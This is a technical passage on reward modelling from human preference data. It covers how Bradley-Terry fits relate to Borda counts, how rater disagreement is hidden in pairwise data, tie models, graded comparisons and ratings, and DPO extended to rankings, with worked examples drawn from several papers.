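Two different groups of raters can split the same way on every pairwise query. For example, suppose raters compare the long, medium and short explanations of autumn leaves (B, A and C). In the first group, half the raters rank them long, medium, short, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. In the second group, all six possible orders are equally common.

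| Group | Every pair | Best of three: long | Best of three: medium | Best of three: short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 50 to 50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Six orders | 50 to 50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A Bradley-Terry fit to the pairs gives all three explanations the same reward in both groups, but a developer would probably want to treat the groups differently. Raters in the first group disagree about length, so a chatbot could learn how much detail each user likes, or settle on the medium version as a compromise, although it is nobody's favourite. No single trait explains the second group's answers.

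The example still works if raters are inconsistent. Suppose each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for the long, medium and short versions in one camp and the reverse in the other. Every pair still splits evenly, but the medium version is chosen as the single best only 12% of the time.

### What the fitted reward means

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as the rater's identity, that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count regardless of the hidden context, as it did in the examples with near-duplicates.

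The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the pairs uniformly at random and can give each response any reward. Halpern and colleagues give a version for uneven sampling, in which the Borda count is a response's average win rate, weighted by how often each opponent appears in the data. Real reward models have to generalize from a few comparisons per prompt, so they follow this rule only approximately.

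Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the same fit in terms of the comparison data. The only information about preferences in pairwise comparisons is the share of answers that favour each response in each pair. If no set of rewards can reproduce those shares, training finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest KL divergence from them, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

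If each rater always picks the response they like more, the Borda count is equivalent to replacing the value each rater gives a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averaging the percentiles over raters. Converting values to percentiles discards how strongly each rater feels.

### Where it departs from average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and lose 1 from the slight nuisance of seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, lower with the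 information than without.

If the low-income students gained only 2, the average benefit would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the information out, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons like these. They also show that the standard fit gets the order right when disagreement acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response.

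The two can differ even without an intense minority. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, each following a Bradley-Terry model. The last column gives the Borda counts when the three responses appear equally often.

| Response | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average reward | Borda count |
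|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 52.4% |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.7% |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 46.8% |

The second response has the highest average reward, but the standard fit ranks the first above it. Type 2 users prefer the second response to the first by 6 and choose it 99.8% of the time, while type 1 users prefer the first by 5 and choose it 99.3% of the time, so the difference in strength of preference barely affects the choice data. The second response still narrowly wins direct comparisons with the first, but the first ranks higher because it beats the third response 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the second.

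The outcome therefore depends on how often the third response appears. If it makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the fit favours the second response, and if it makes up 4%, the fit favours the first. When Shirali and colleagues made the raters noisier, which is equivalent to halving every reward gap, the second response came out ahead again under equal sampling. Choice probabilities respond almost linearly to small gaps, so less information about preference strength is lost. DPO produces the same ordering because it increases responses' probabilities, relative to the starting model, in order of Borda count.

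In another of their examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average reward. They win 50.3% of their comparisons and lead by only 0.013 in fitted reward, so the reversal is tiny. The larger error is that the fitted rewards don't reflect the 0.33 lead that long and short summaries have in average reward.

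Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers treated the four answers as competing options and estimated a reward for each in three political groups. The last answer had the highest average reward, but the third had the highest Borda count. This is a weak test because respondents were describing their own plans, not judging which answer was best.

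Average benefit is itself a debatable target. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of users' rewards give the same ranking under every set of rewards that fits the preference data. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off user fails this test because each user's rewards include an unknown constant, and changing that constant can change who is worst off. But an average gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, and its critics complain that these are often bland. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how much average satisfaction training on preference data can lose in the worst case.

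### Red, blue and green

In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, adding an option reversed the trained policy's choice, which follows directly from the Borda result. Of five people ranking colours, two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Between red and blue alone, blue wins by three votes to two. When green is added, red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two.

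Red gains because all five people prefer it to green, while only three prefer blue to green. No one has changed their mind about red and blue, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts red's reward about 0.31 above blue's and so predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. The policy switched almost completely from blue to red only because the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. With a penalty strength of β = 1, a gap of 0.31 would multiply the odds of red over blue by only 1.4.

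The majority's choice can lose in this way even if it also has the higher average benefit. If the three people who prefer blue care a great deal and the other two hardly care, the average also favours blue, but the comparisons and the fitted rewards stay the same.

Collecting full rankings and splitting them into pairs would have given the same result, because the comparisons are the same. A logit fit to single-best choices would have picked blue, which is the first choice of 60%. With near-duplicates, however, single-best choices reversed the majority's preference and pairs did not. Halpern and colleagues mention another common practice, in which developers replace the answers on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The result then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Blue would rank first because it wins both of its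 contests, but this practice needs several answers to each query and discards the size of every majority.

Raters can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the three who prefer blue claimed to like green better than red, red would win only four comparisons, green five and blue six. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to do this.

When rewards tie, as in the two groups at the start of this section, the policy may still favour one option. *Jackpot* also simulated three equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle, so every colour had the same Borda count. The RLHF policy ended up choosing green almost every time, presumably because small errors in the reward model broke the tie.

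### What a third option adds

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when raters' tastes vary in ways the developer can't observe, pairwise comparisons do not identify the preferences in the population, but rankings of three or more responses do.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* proves a similar result for populations in which the rewards a random rater gives to n options follow a multivariate normal distribution. Each option has a mean reward, and the covariances describe how rewards for different options vary together. In the group with two camps, for example, people who give the long explanation an above-average reward give the short one a below-average reward. Choices depend only on the differences between rewards and not on their scale, so the paper fixes the overall level and the total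 variance by convention.

Pairwise comparisons supply too few shares to determine the distribution. After these conventions, the distribution has n − 1 free means and n(n − 1)/2 − 1 free variances and covariances. There are only n(n − 1)/2 pairwise shares, which is n − 2 fewer than the number of unknowns. With three options, there are four unknowns and three shares, so infinitely many distributions fit the same data. If the means are equal, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the covariances are.

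Single-best choices from three options fill the gap through a simple identity. People who prefer j to k either like j best of all three or put i above it. So

P(i, j, k) = P(j over k) − P(j is best of the three)

For the order long, medium, short, this gives 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in the first group and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the second, which are the true proportions. The identity requires pairwise answers as well as single-best choices, because with three options the single-best shares alone provide only two independent numbers.

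The rest of the proof is geometric. Only differences between rewards matter, so a rater's rewards for three options correspond to a point in a plane, and the population forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Three lines, one for each pair of options, divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. Stretching the plane makes the cloud round. The pairwise shares then give each line's distance from the cloud's centre, and the ranking probabilities give the angles between the lines. These distances and angles determine how far the plane was stretched, and so the original means and covariances. With more than three options, the proof combines overlapping triples, using the pairs they share to put them on a common scale.

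The identity assumes that a rater's rewards are the same whether the query shows two options or three. If a decoy effect raised j's share, anyone using the formula would mistake the effect for a pattern of tastes. The error would be obvious in extreme cases. For example, if j won 50% of its comparisons with k but was chosen 55% of the time when i was also present, the formula would give the ranking i, j, k a probability of −5%.

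### Estimating disagreement from pairs alone

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method seems to get around this limit. Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of rewards instead of a single number, and learns the range from ordinary pairwise comparisons. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

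where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that divides opinion has a large s, which pulls its win rates towards 50%.

The formula assumes that a rater's rewards for different responses are independent, so it sets to zero the covariances that pairwise data can't identify. If the rewards are correlated, the estimated spreads can be wrong. The method also can't distinguish the two groups at the start of this section, because any spreads fit a 50-50 split when the means are equal.

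This method can still be useful when the disagreement affects some responses more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons asked which response was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. The reward models had no information about which question the rater had answered. When trained on the combined data, the method attributed 53% of the variation in reward to the responses themselves, compared with 89% for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that the models lacked information that affected the raters' choices.

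They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe response with a harmful one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
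| Distributional, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a version of the method that estimates a probability for each of several reward levels. The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's estimated reward distribution, so it penalizes responses that are good by one standard and bad by the other. The improvement came entirely from this score, since the same model's average rewards did worse than the standard model.

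### Two answers from one person

A developer who records which answers came from the same person can tell the two groups apart without showing anyone three options at once. A consistent rater who prefers long to medium and medium to short must rank them long, medium, short. Half the raters in the first group would give both answers, but only a sixth in the second. The developer can therefore learn the same ranking probabilities from two pairwise queries that share a response as from a ranking of three, provided that each rater answers both queries.

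Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this idea in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They represent each person's tastes by a unit vector θ and each response by a feature vector. The person's benefit from a response is the inner product of the two. A comparison shows whether θ · q is positive, where q is the difference between the two responses' vectors. The analysis assumes that the developer can reach many people and find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Ge and colleagues assume consistent answers in their main proofs, but extend the results to noisy answers such as those of a Bradley-Terry model.

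| Answers per person | What unlimited people would reveal |
|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | The average of everyone's θ, but not the spread |
| Two pairwise comparisons | The whole distribution of θ |
| One comparison that also records strong preferences | The whole distribution of θ |

To see why one comparison reveals the average, suppose the developer asks about random directions and averages the q vectors, reversing those where the answer was no. By symmetry, each person's expected contribution points along their own θ and has the same length as everyone else's, so the result points along the average θ.

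With one answer per person, pairwise data doesn't show the spread of opinion, because two people with opposite tastes, θ and −θ, give opposite answers to every query. If two people who disagree about length are replaced by two who disagree about technical vocabulary, the spread of opinion changes but the share of yes answers to each query stays the same. Two answers per person reveal the difference because the developer can see which answers go together.

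The first row of the table is compatible with the proof that comparisons can't reveal average benefit, because Ge and colleagues assume much more varied queries, which can show trade-offs. A student who would accept a badly written answer to get the Pell Grant information reveals how much they value that information compared with good writing. Giving every θ a length of one also means that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. This assumption is as much about fairness as about psychology, and no comparison could confirm it.

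A developer who knows the spread can pursue other goals. Ge and colleagues consider penalizing responses whose benefits vary widely between people, or choosing a small set of responses so that each person likes at least one. If the developer could offer two explanations of autumn leaves, the second goal would mean choosing the long and short versions for the group with two camps.

In practice, it is hard to find responses that differ in exactly the right direction. Commercial labelling also has the opposite structure, in which a few raters each answer many queries. That is enough to learn those raters' tastes in detail, but it reveals little about how tastes vary among millions of users.

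### What a 70 to 30 split can hide

Some apparent disagreement doesn't reflect differences in taste. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three quantities for each pairwise query. The first, μ, is the share of people who pick A minus the share who pick B. The second, τ, measures lasting disagreement as the variance between people in their own average answer, counting A as +1 and B as −1. The third, α, is the share of people who have no clear preference but must choose anyway.

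Anonymous forced choices identify only μ. For the 70 to 30 split from the first section, μ is 0.4. Under Saravanan and colleagues' formulas, α can then be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. The table shows three possible combinations, assuming that people without a preference choose at random.

| What lies behind the split | τ | α | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their earlier answer | Would say "no preference" |
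|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A and 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% | 60% |

A developer should respond differently to each case. In the first, collecting more answers and averaging them is reasonable. In the second, averaging would overrule 30% of people, who might be better served by a personalized model. In the third, nobody prefers B.

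Repeating queries identifies τ, because the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves is exactly τ/2. In the last row, the difference is 12 percentage points and τ is 0.24. Allowing raters to abstain identifies α directly. Neither measure can replace the other, so a developer who wants to know both τ and α has to repeat queries and allow abstentions.

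Measuring τ for a single query takes many answers. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer choosing between the three responses just described. With their settings, the formal guarantee for one query at 95% confidence would require about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers and 36,000 single answers. These bounds are conservative. The simulation worked reliably with 512 single answers and at most 64 each of repeated answers and answers with abstention, which is still far more than developers normally collect per query.

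Estimating the average over a whole dataset would take only three answers per query, two from the same rater some days apart and one from somebody else. In the memory study described earlier, people changed 32% of their choices when they repeated their comparisons. Two people forced to choose can't disagree more than half the time on average, so lasting differences could account for at most 18 percentage points of any disagreement between people like these. This calculation treats the repeated answers as independent, but raters who remember their earlier choice will repeat it, which makes their disagreement with others look more lasting than it is.

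Indifference seems common enough to matter. Raters in the Bansal experiment could answer "equal", and did so in 31% of comparisons. But an abstention is ambiguous, since Saravanan and colleagues use the same symbol, α, for ties, refusals and responses that a rater finds impossible to compare.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict between a person's own priorities. In its highly simplified simulations, letting people report indecision avoided the distortions caused by forced answers and made learning much faster, even when the answers did not separate indifference from conflict. The paper also shows that some combinations of priorities cannot be identified from the kind of pairwise query it studies, so richer queries are still needed even when people can abstain.

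### Keeping pairs and recording more

The easiest addition to pairwise data is probably a rater's identity, which can be an anonymous number. Preference datasets usually omit it, according to Ge and colleagues. Shirali and colleagues use it to link each answer to another from the same person, which lets them approximately correct DPO. DPO's error comes from treating the average of σ(gap) over users as if it were σ of the average gap. The two differ more when the gaps vary more between users, and linked answers provide information about that variation.

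An exact correction is harder, even if one user of every type answers every query. Suppose there are m types, and Δ is how much a given type prefers A to B. All of them pick A with a probability equal to the product of their values of σ(Δ), and all pick B with a probability equal to the product of their values of σ(−Δ). Because σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = exp(Δ), dividing the first product by the second gives

P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = exp(sum of the Δ values)

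The logarithm of this ratio, divided by m, is the average reward gap. So a DPO-style loss that uses only unanimous answers can recover the right policy.

This method discards a lot of data. In Shirali and colleagues' example with three responses, one type of rater prefers the first response to the second by 5, and the other prefers the second to the first by 6. Both types choose the first response in 0.25% of queries and the second in 0.67%. The ratio is exp(−1), which correctly gives an average preference of 0.5 for the second response, but the method leaves more than 99% of the answers unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss of this kind can use the rest. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the rewards, which requires more training and storage.

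Other researchers still use anonymous pairwise data but change the fitting method. *The Sign Estimator* argues that standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a simple replacement. But no fitting method can distinguish the two groups at the start of this section, because their anonymous pairwise data are identical.

Two linked pairs, which have one response in common, also require a rater to read only three different responses, the same number as a ranking of three. They avoid context effects from a third option on the screen, but the developer has to send both pairs to the same rater, who will need to reread the shared response if the pairs appear far apart.

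Response times might show how strongly people feel, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. In the Pell Grant example, quick answers from the minority and slow ones from the majority would suggest that the minority had more at stake. But when responses are long, raters spend most of their time reading, and a very quick answer may only mean that the rater skipped the text. A developer would have to compare each response time with the same rater's usual time for text of similar length, which again requires a record of who answered.

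## Ties, strength of preference and ratings

When raters compare two responses, developers can learn more than which one they prefer without giving them more to read. Developers can allow ties, ask how much better the preferred response is, or ask for a rating of each response.

### What a forced choice does to a tie

Suppose 40% of raters prefer A to B, 20% prefer B and 40% find them equally good. If the query has no tie option and the indifferent raters choose at random, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the fitted reward gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Among raters who have a preference, A wins by 2 to 1, which gives a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of A over B by 58 in the first case and by about 1,000 in the second.

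A tie-breaking rule can reverse the gap, whereas random choices only shrink it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA whose raters were instructed to prefer the shorter of two responses they considered otherwise tied. If B is shorter and every indifferent rater follows that rule, B wins 60% of the comparisons.

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. Some raters still wrote in their comments that the two responses were equal. Raters preferred the second response more often than the first (41.6% to 36.5%), and most of that imbalance came from "slightly better" answers. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but position may also have swayed raters who saw little difference between the two.

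### Two models of a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties decades ago. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, a rater perceives the reward gap with some random error and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α. So

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α)

P(B over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model, from 1970, instead keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins equal to exp(r(A) − r(B)):

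P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B))/2)]

The last term in the denominator is the weight of a tie, and ν controls how common ties are. A tie behaves like a third option with a reward halfway between the other two, plus a constant.

The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models give different gaps for the 40/20/40 split. Davidson gives 0.69, the same as discarding the ties. Rao-Kupper gives 0.49, with a threshold of 0.90, because it assumes that raters who call a tie still perceive a faint difference. If those raters had to choose and followed that perception, A would win 62% of all comparisons, close to the 60% expected if they chose at random. A developer could compare the models by giving some raters a tie option and others none. A few hundred forced choices would distinguish 60% from the 67% that Davidson implies if tied raters split in the same proportion as the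 other raters, but distinguishing 60% from 62% would take thousands.

Across many pairs with the same α or ν, frequent ties are evidence that two responses are close, though a single pair can't show which gap is right. Discarding ties loses that evidence. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proposes a correction for the bias that ignoring ties causes in measured preference strength, and calls for more human-labelled data that include ties.

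A rater may also choose a tie because their own priorities conflict. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) give raters separate answers for "equivalent" and "incomparable". A small improvement to one response would settle a true tie, but might not settle a conflict. Drago and colleagues represent each option by a separate utility for each objective, and prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, so training can get stuck in a local optimum.

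### Ties in DPO

Developers using DPO usually discard near-ties, as the developers of Llama 3 did. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead incorporates both tie models into the DPO loss. Training then widens the gap between the two implied rewards when a pair has a winner, as in standard DPO, and pushes the gap towards zero when the pair is tied.

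Chen and colleagues tested the two tie models mainly on machine translation. A model generated 32 translations of each sentence, which were scored with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations made up a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores a tied pair. When the tied pairs were added to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation treated as the winner, translation quality fell. With either tie model, quality stayed about as high as with clear pairs alone, and the policy drifted less from the starting model.

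Leaving out ties also made DPO overconfident. On new tied pairs, the policy trained only on clear pairs usually implied a preference probability close to 0% or 100%. When Chen and colleagues used its implied rewards to classify pairs as wins or ties under the Rao-Kupper model, they identified 33% of the ties, compared with 72% for the policy trained with that model. However, no person declared any of these ties, and half the translation pairs were ties by design.

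*TODO* (2024) also built a Rao-Kupper-style model into DPO. Guo, Yin and colleagues set α to 0.5, which implies that two equally good responses tie about 24% of the time. They tested the model on UltraFeedback, where a tie meant GPT-4 had given both responses the same quality score, and on Chatarena, which people had labelled. The table shows how accurately Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, predicted preferences after training.

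| Training data | DPO, no ties | DPO, with ties | TODO, no ties | TODO, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (20% ties) | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Chatarena (17% ties) | 77.5% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Ties improved TODO's accuracy only on the human-labelled data. With 1,500 test pairs, as in the UltraFeedback test, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

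Guo and colleagues also report that TODO beats DPO on data without ties. Mistral-7B averaged 71.0 on six general benchmarks after TODO and 66.2 after DPO. Without ties, the two losses differ only in the 0.5 that TODO subtracts from the reward gap, so tied data can't explain this result. DPO's average rose to 70.6 when a tenth of the pairs were mislabelled ties and fell to 65.6 when three-tenths were, which suggests that the training runs varied a lot.

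### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A grade can enter training in three ways. Write d for r(A) − r(B), and suppose a rater prefers A.

- As a margin m, the loss is −ln σ(d − m). Meta's developers introduced this loss for Llama 2 in 2023. A higher grade requires a wider gap before the loss becomes small.
- As a weight m, the loss is −m ln σ(d), which has the same effect as repeating the comparison m times.
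- As a soft label p, the loss is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), as if a share p of raters had preferred A. A soft label of 50% is a tie.

These losses treat disagreement differently. Suppose 70 raters prefer A, 30 prefer B, and all 100 give the same grade. The table shows the fitted gap with illustrative values of m = 1 and p = 0.6 for "slightly better" and m = 3 and p = 0.95 for "much better".

| Use of the grade | All say "slightly" | All say "much" |
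|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Margin | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| Weight | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Soft label | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The margin widens the gap between the two responses' rewards even when every rater says "slightly", so the rewards no longer predict how often raters choose A. Soft labels count uncertainty twice, once in the grade and again in the split between raters, so they make more sense when each pair has one averaged answer. The weight has no effect within this pair, but it makes "much better" pairs count more than others when the reward model can't fit every pair.

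Weights also give more influence to a minority with strong preferences. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the 80% who find the information a slight nuisance choose "slightly better" and the 20% who benefit choose "much better". With weights of 1 and 3, the totals are 80 and 60, so the fitted gap against showing the information falls from 1.39 to 0.29. The gap would reverse only if "much better" counted more than four times as much as "slightly better".

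This works only if grades measure how much people care, but the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines define grades mostly by the kind of fault. Under these guidelines, raters choose "much better" when one response is correct and the other isn't, and "slightly better" only when the two are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. A rater with no interest in leaves would therefore still grade A "much better" than the claim about frost (D).

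### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a closer test of ratings against comparisons than the Bansal experiment, where different people gave the ratings and the comparisons. Each rater saw a prompt with two responses, rated both on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared them on a six-point scale with no midpoint. Raters could also mark both responses as invalid. Three to five people answered most queries.

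Differences in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded comparisons. Raters saw both responses while rating them, which probably made the two formats agree more than if raters had seen one response at a time. Even so, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, a preference that a five-point scale is too coarse to show.

The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. They also dropped the 22% of pairs with an average near zero. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, largely because these steps removed the disagreement. This left 6,766 pairs for training, while the ratings covered two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts.

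They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The models trained on ratings learned to predict the rating itself. The scores below are from RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, grades ignored | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, grades as margins | 91.5 |
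| Comparisons, grades as weights | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with weights | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into comparisons | 92.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if training uses the grades, and that the two complement each other. The order of the scores is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model. The advantage of weights over margins nearly disappeared in DPO, where the three ways of treating grades scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a GPT-4 model, with standard errors of about 1.7.

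The converted ratings in the last row unsurprisingly added nothing to a model that had already learned from the same ratings. DPO gives a better test. The model trained on converted ratings scored 32.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.4 for the model trained on real comparisons and 38.1 for the model before tuning. Conversion discards the absolute level of each rating and can't recover a preference between two responses that both got a 3. Wang and colleagues also suspect that people bring different expectations to comparing responses than to rating them.

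Raters' written reasons didn't help either. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The researchers caution that the dataset was small and the comments had no fixed format. NVIDIA released another dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, in 2025.

### Whose scale is it?

Different people may use the same rating scale differently. Suppose a lenient rater would give A a 4 and B a 5, while a strict rater would give A a 2 and B a 3. Both prefer B, but if the lenient rater sees only A and the strict one sees only B, A gets the higher score. Having each person rate both responses removes the problem, because a rater's leniency cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. Graded comparisons have the same advantage, but one person may still say "much better" where another says "slightly better".

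Ratings provide an absolute measure of quality, which comparisons do not. In HelpSteer2, a predicted helpfulness of 4 means a perfectly helpful response, so a developer can discard all responses that score below a threshold. The best model trained on comparisons gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one.

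### Strength without asking for it

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of preference strengths within a group of similar comparisons, such as those from one rater, so the strengths don't need a common scale across groups. They can be inferred from any noisy signal, including response time. If a rater chose A over D in 20 seconds and A over B in 60, the method treats the first preference as stronger.

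It then fits a Plackett-Luce model to a ranking of the comparisons themselves. With g₁ for the reward gap in the faster comparison and g₂ for the gap in the slower one, the probability of this order is

exp(g₁) / [exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1] × exp(g₂) / [exp(g₂) + 1]

The 1 in each denominator represents a dummy comparison with a gap of zero. The dummy is always ranked last, which pushes the other two gaps to be positive. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so comparisons without a strength signal can go into the same training set.

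In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared model responses. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did poorly, possibly because the recorded times also covered extra questions about strength, categories and reasons.

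Agreement is the most successful signal but also the most expensive to collect. With it, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry, but every pair had four answers. The result doesn't show whether a developer who would otherwise collect one answer per pair would gain more from three extra answers about the same pair or from three new pairs.

### A grade or another response

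The value of a grade can be calculated the same way as the value of a longer list. Suppose two responses are equally good, and the rater perceives the gap between them with the random error that Bradley-Terry implies, then reports which of k equally common grades the perceived gap falls into. That answer is worth (4/3)(1 − 1/k²) plain comparisons.

| Query | Responses to read | Worth in plain comparisons |
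|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison with a tie option | 2 | 1.19 |
| Comparison on a six-point scale | 2 | 1.30 |
| Single-best choice of 3 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Full ranking of 3 | 3 | 2.33 |

If the rater will only pick the best response, adding a grade to a comparison of two responses is more efficient than adding a third response. The two additions are nearly equally useful, but a third response means about 50% more reading. In theory, a full ranking of three responses is a better use of time than a grade, provided that raters order all three carefully and the third isn't a near-duplicate.

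Grades are more useful when the winner is predictable, because they still vary when the winner doesn't. On the same six-point scale, one graded comparison of A with the claim about frost is worth 3.2 plain comparisons of the same pair. But a developer who has already selected close pairs gets only the smaller gain in the table.

These figures assume that all raters use the same cut-offs between grades. If they don't, part of the variation in grades comes from differences between raters. The small gain from stated strength of preference on MultiPref suggests that real grades are less informative than the calculation implies.

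## How the format reaches the trained policy

Reinforcement learning tunes the policy using only the reward model's scores, so the tuning software doesn't have to handle the format of the raters' answers. DPO has no reward model, so the policy's own loss has to account for that format.

### DPO for lists

Write h(y) for β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), the reward that a policy implies for response y, apart from the β ln Z that all responses to a prompt share. As in the pairwise case, that shared term cancels when these rewards go into the logit choice model, which leaves

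P(A from A, B, C, D) = exp(h(A)) / [exp(h(A)) + exp(h(B)) + exp(h(C)) + exp(h(D))]

The loss for a rater who picked A is the negative logarithm of this probability:

ln[exp(h(A)) + exp(h(B)) + exp(h(C)) + exp(h(D))] − h(A)

With two options, this is the ordinary DPO loss. For a full ranking, the Plackett-Luce model sums one such term per pick, each covering only the responses still unranked.

The gradient has the same form as for a reward model, but it pushes the log-probabilities of the responses up or down and is multiplied by β. The table shows the total pushes, in units of β, for the four explanations of autumn leaves. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so all four implied rewards are zero. In the "later" rows, the exponentials of the implied rewards have reached the ratio 14 : 6 : 4 : 1.

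| Stage | Data | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A over D | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Start | A is the best of four | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Start | Ranking A, B, C, D | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| Later | A over D | +0.07 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Later | A is the best of four | +0.44 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Later | Ranking A, B, C, D | +0.44 | +0.21 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

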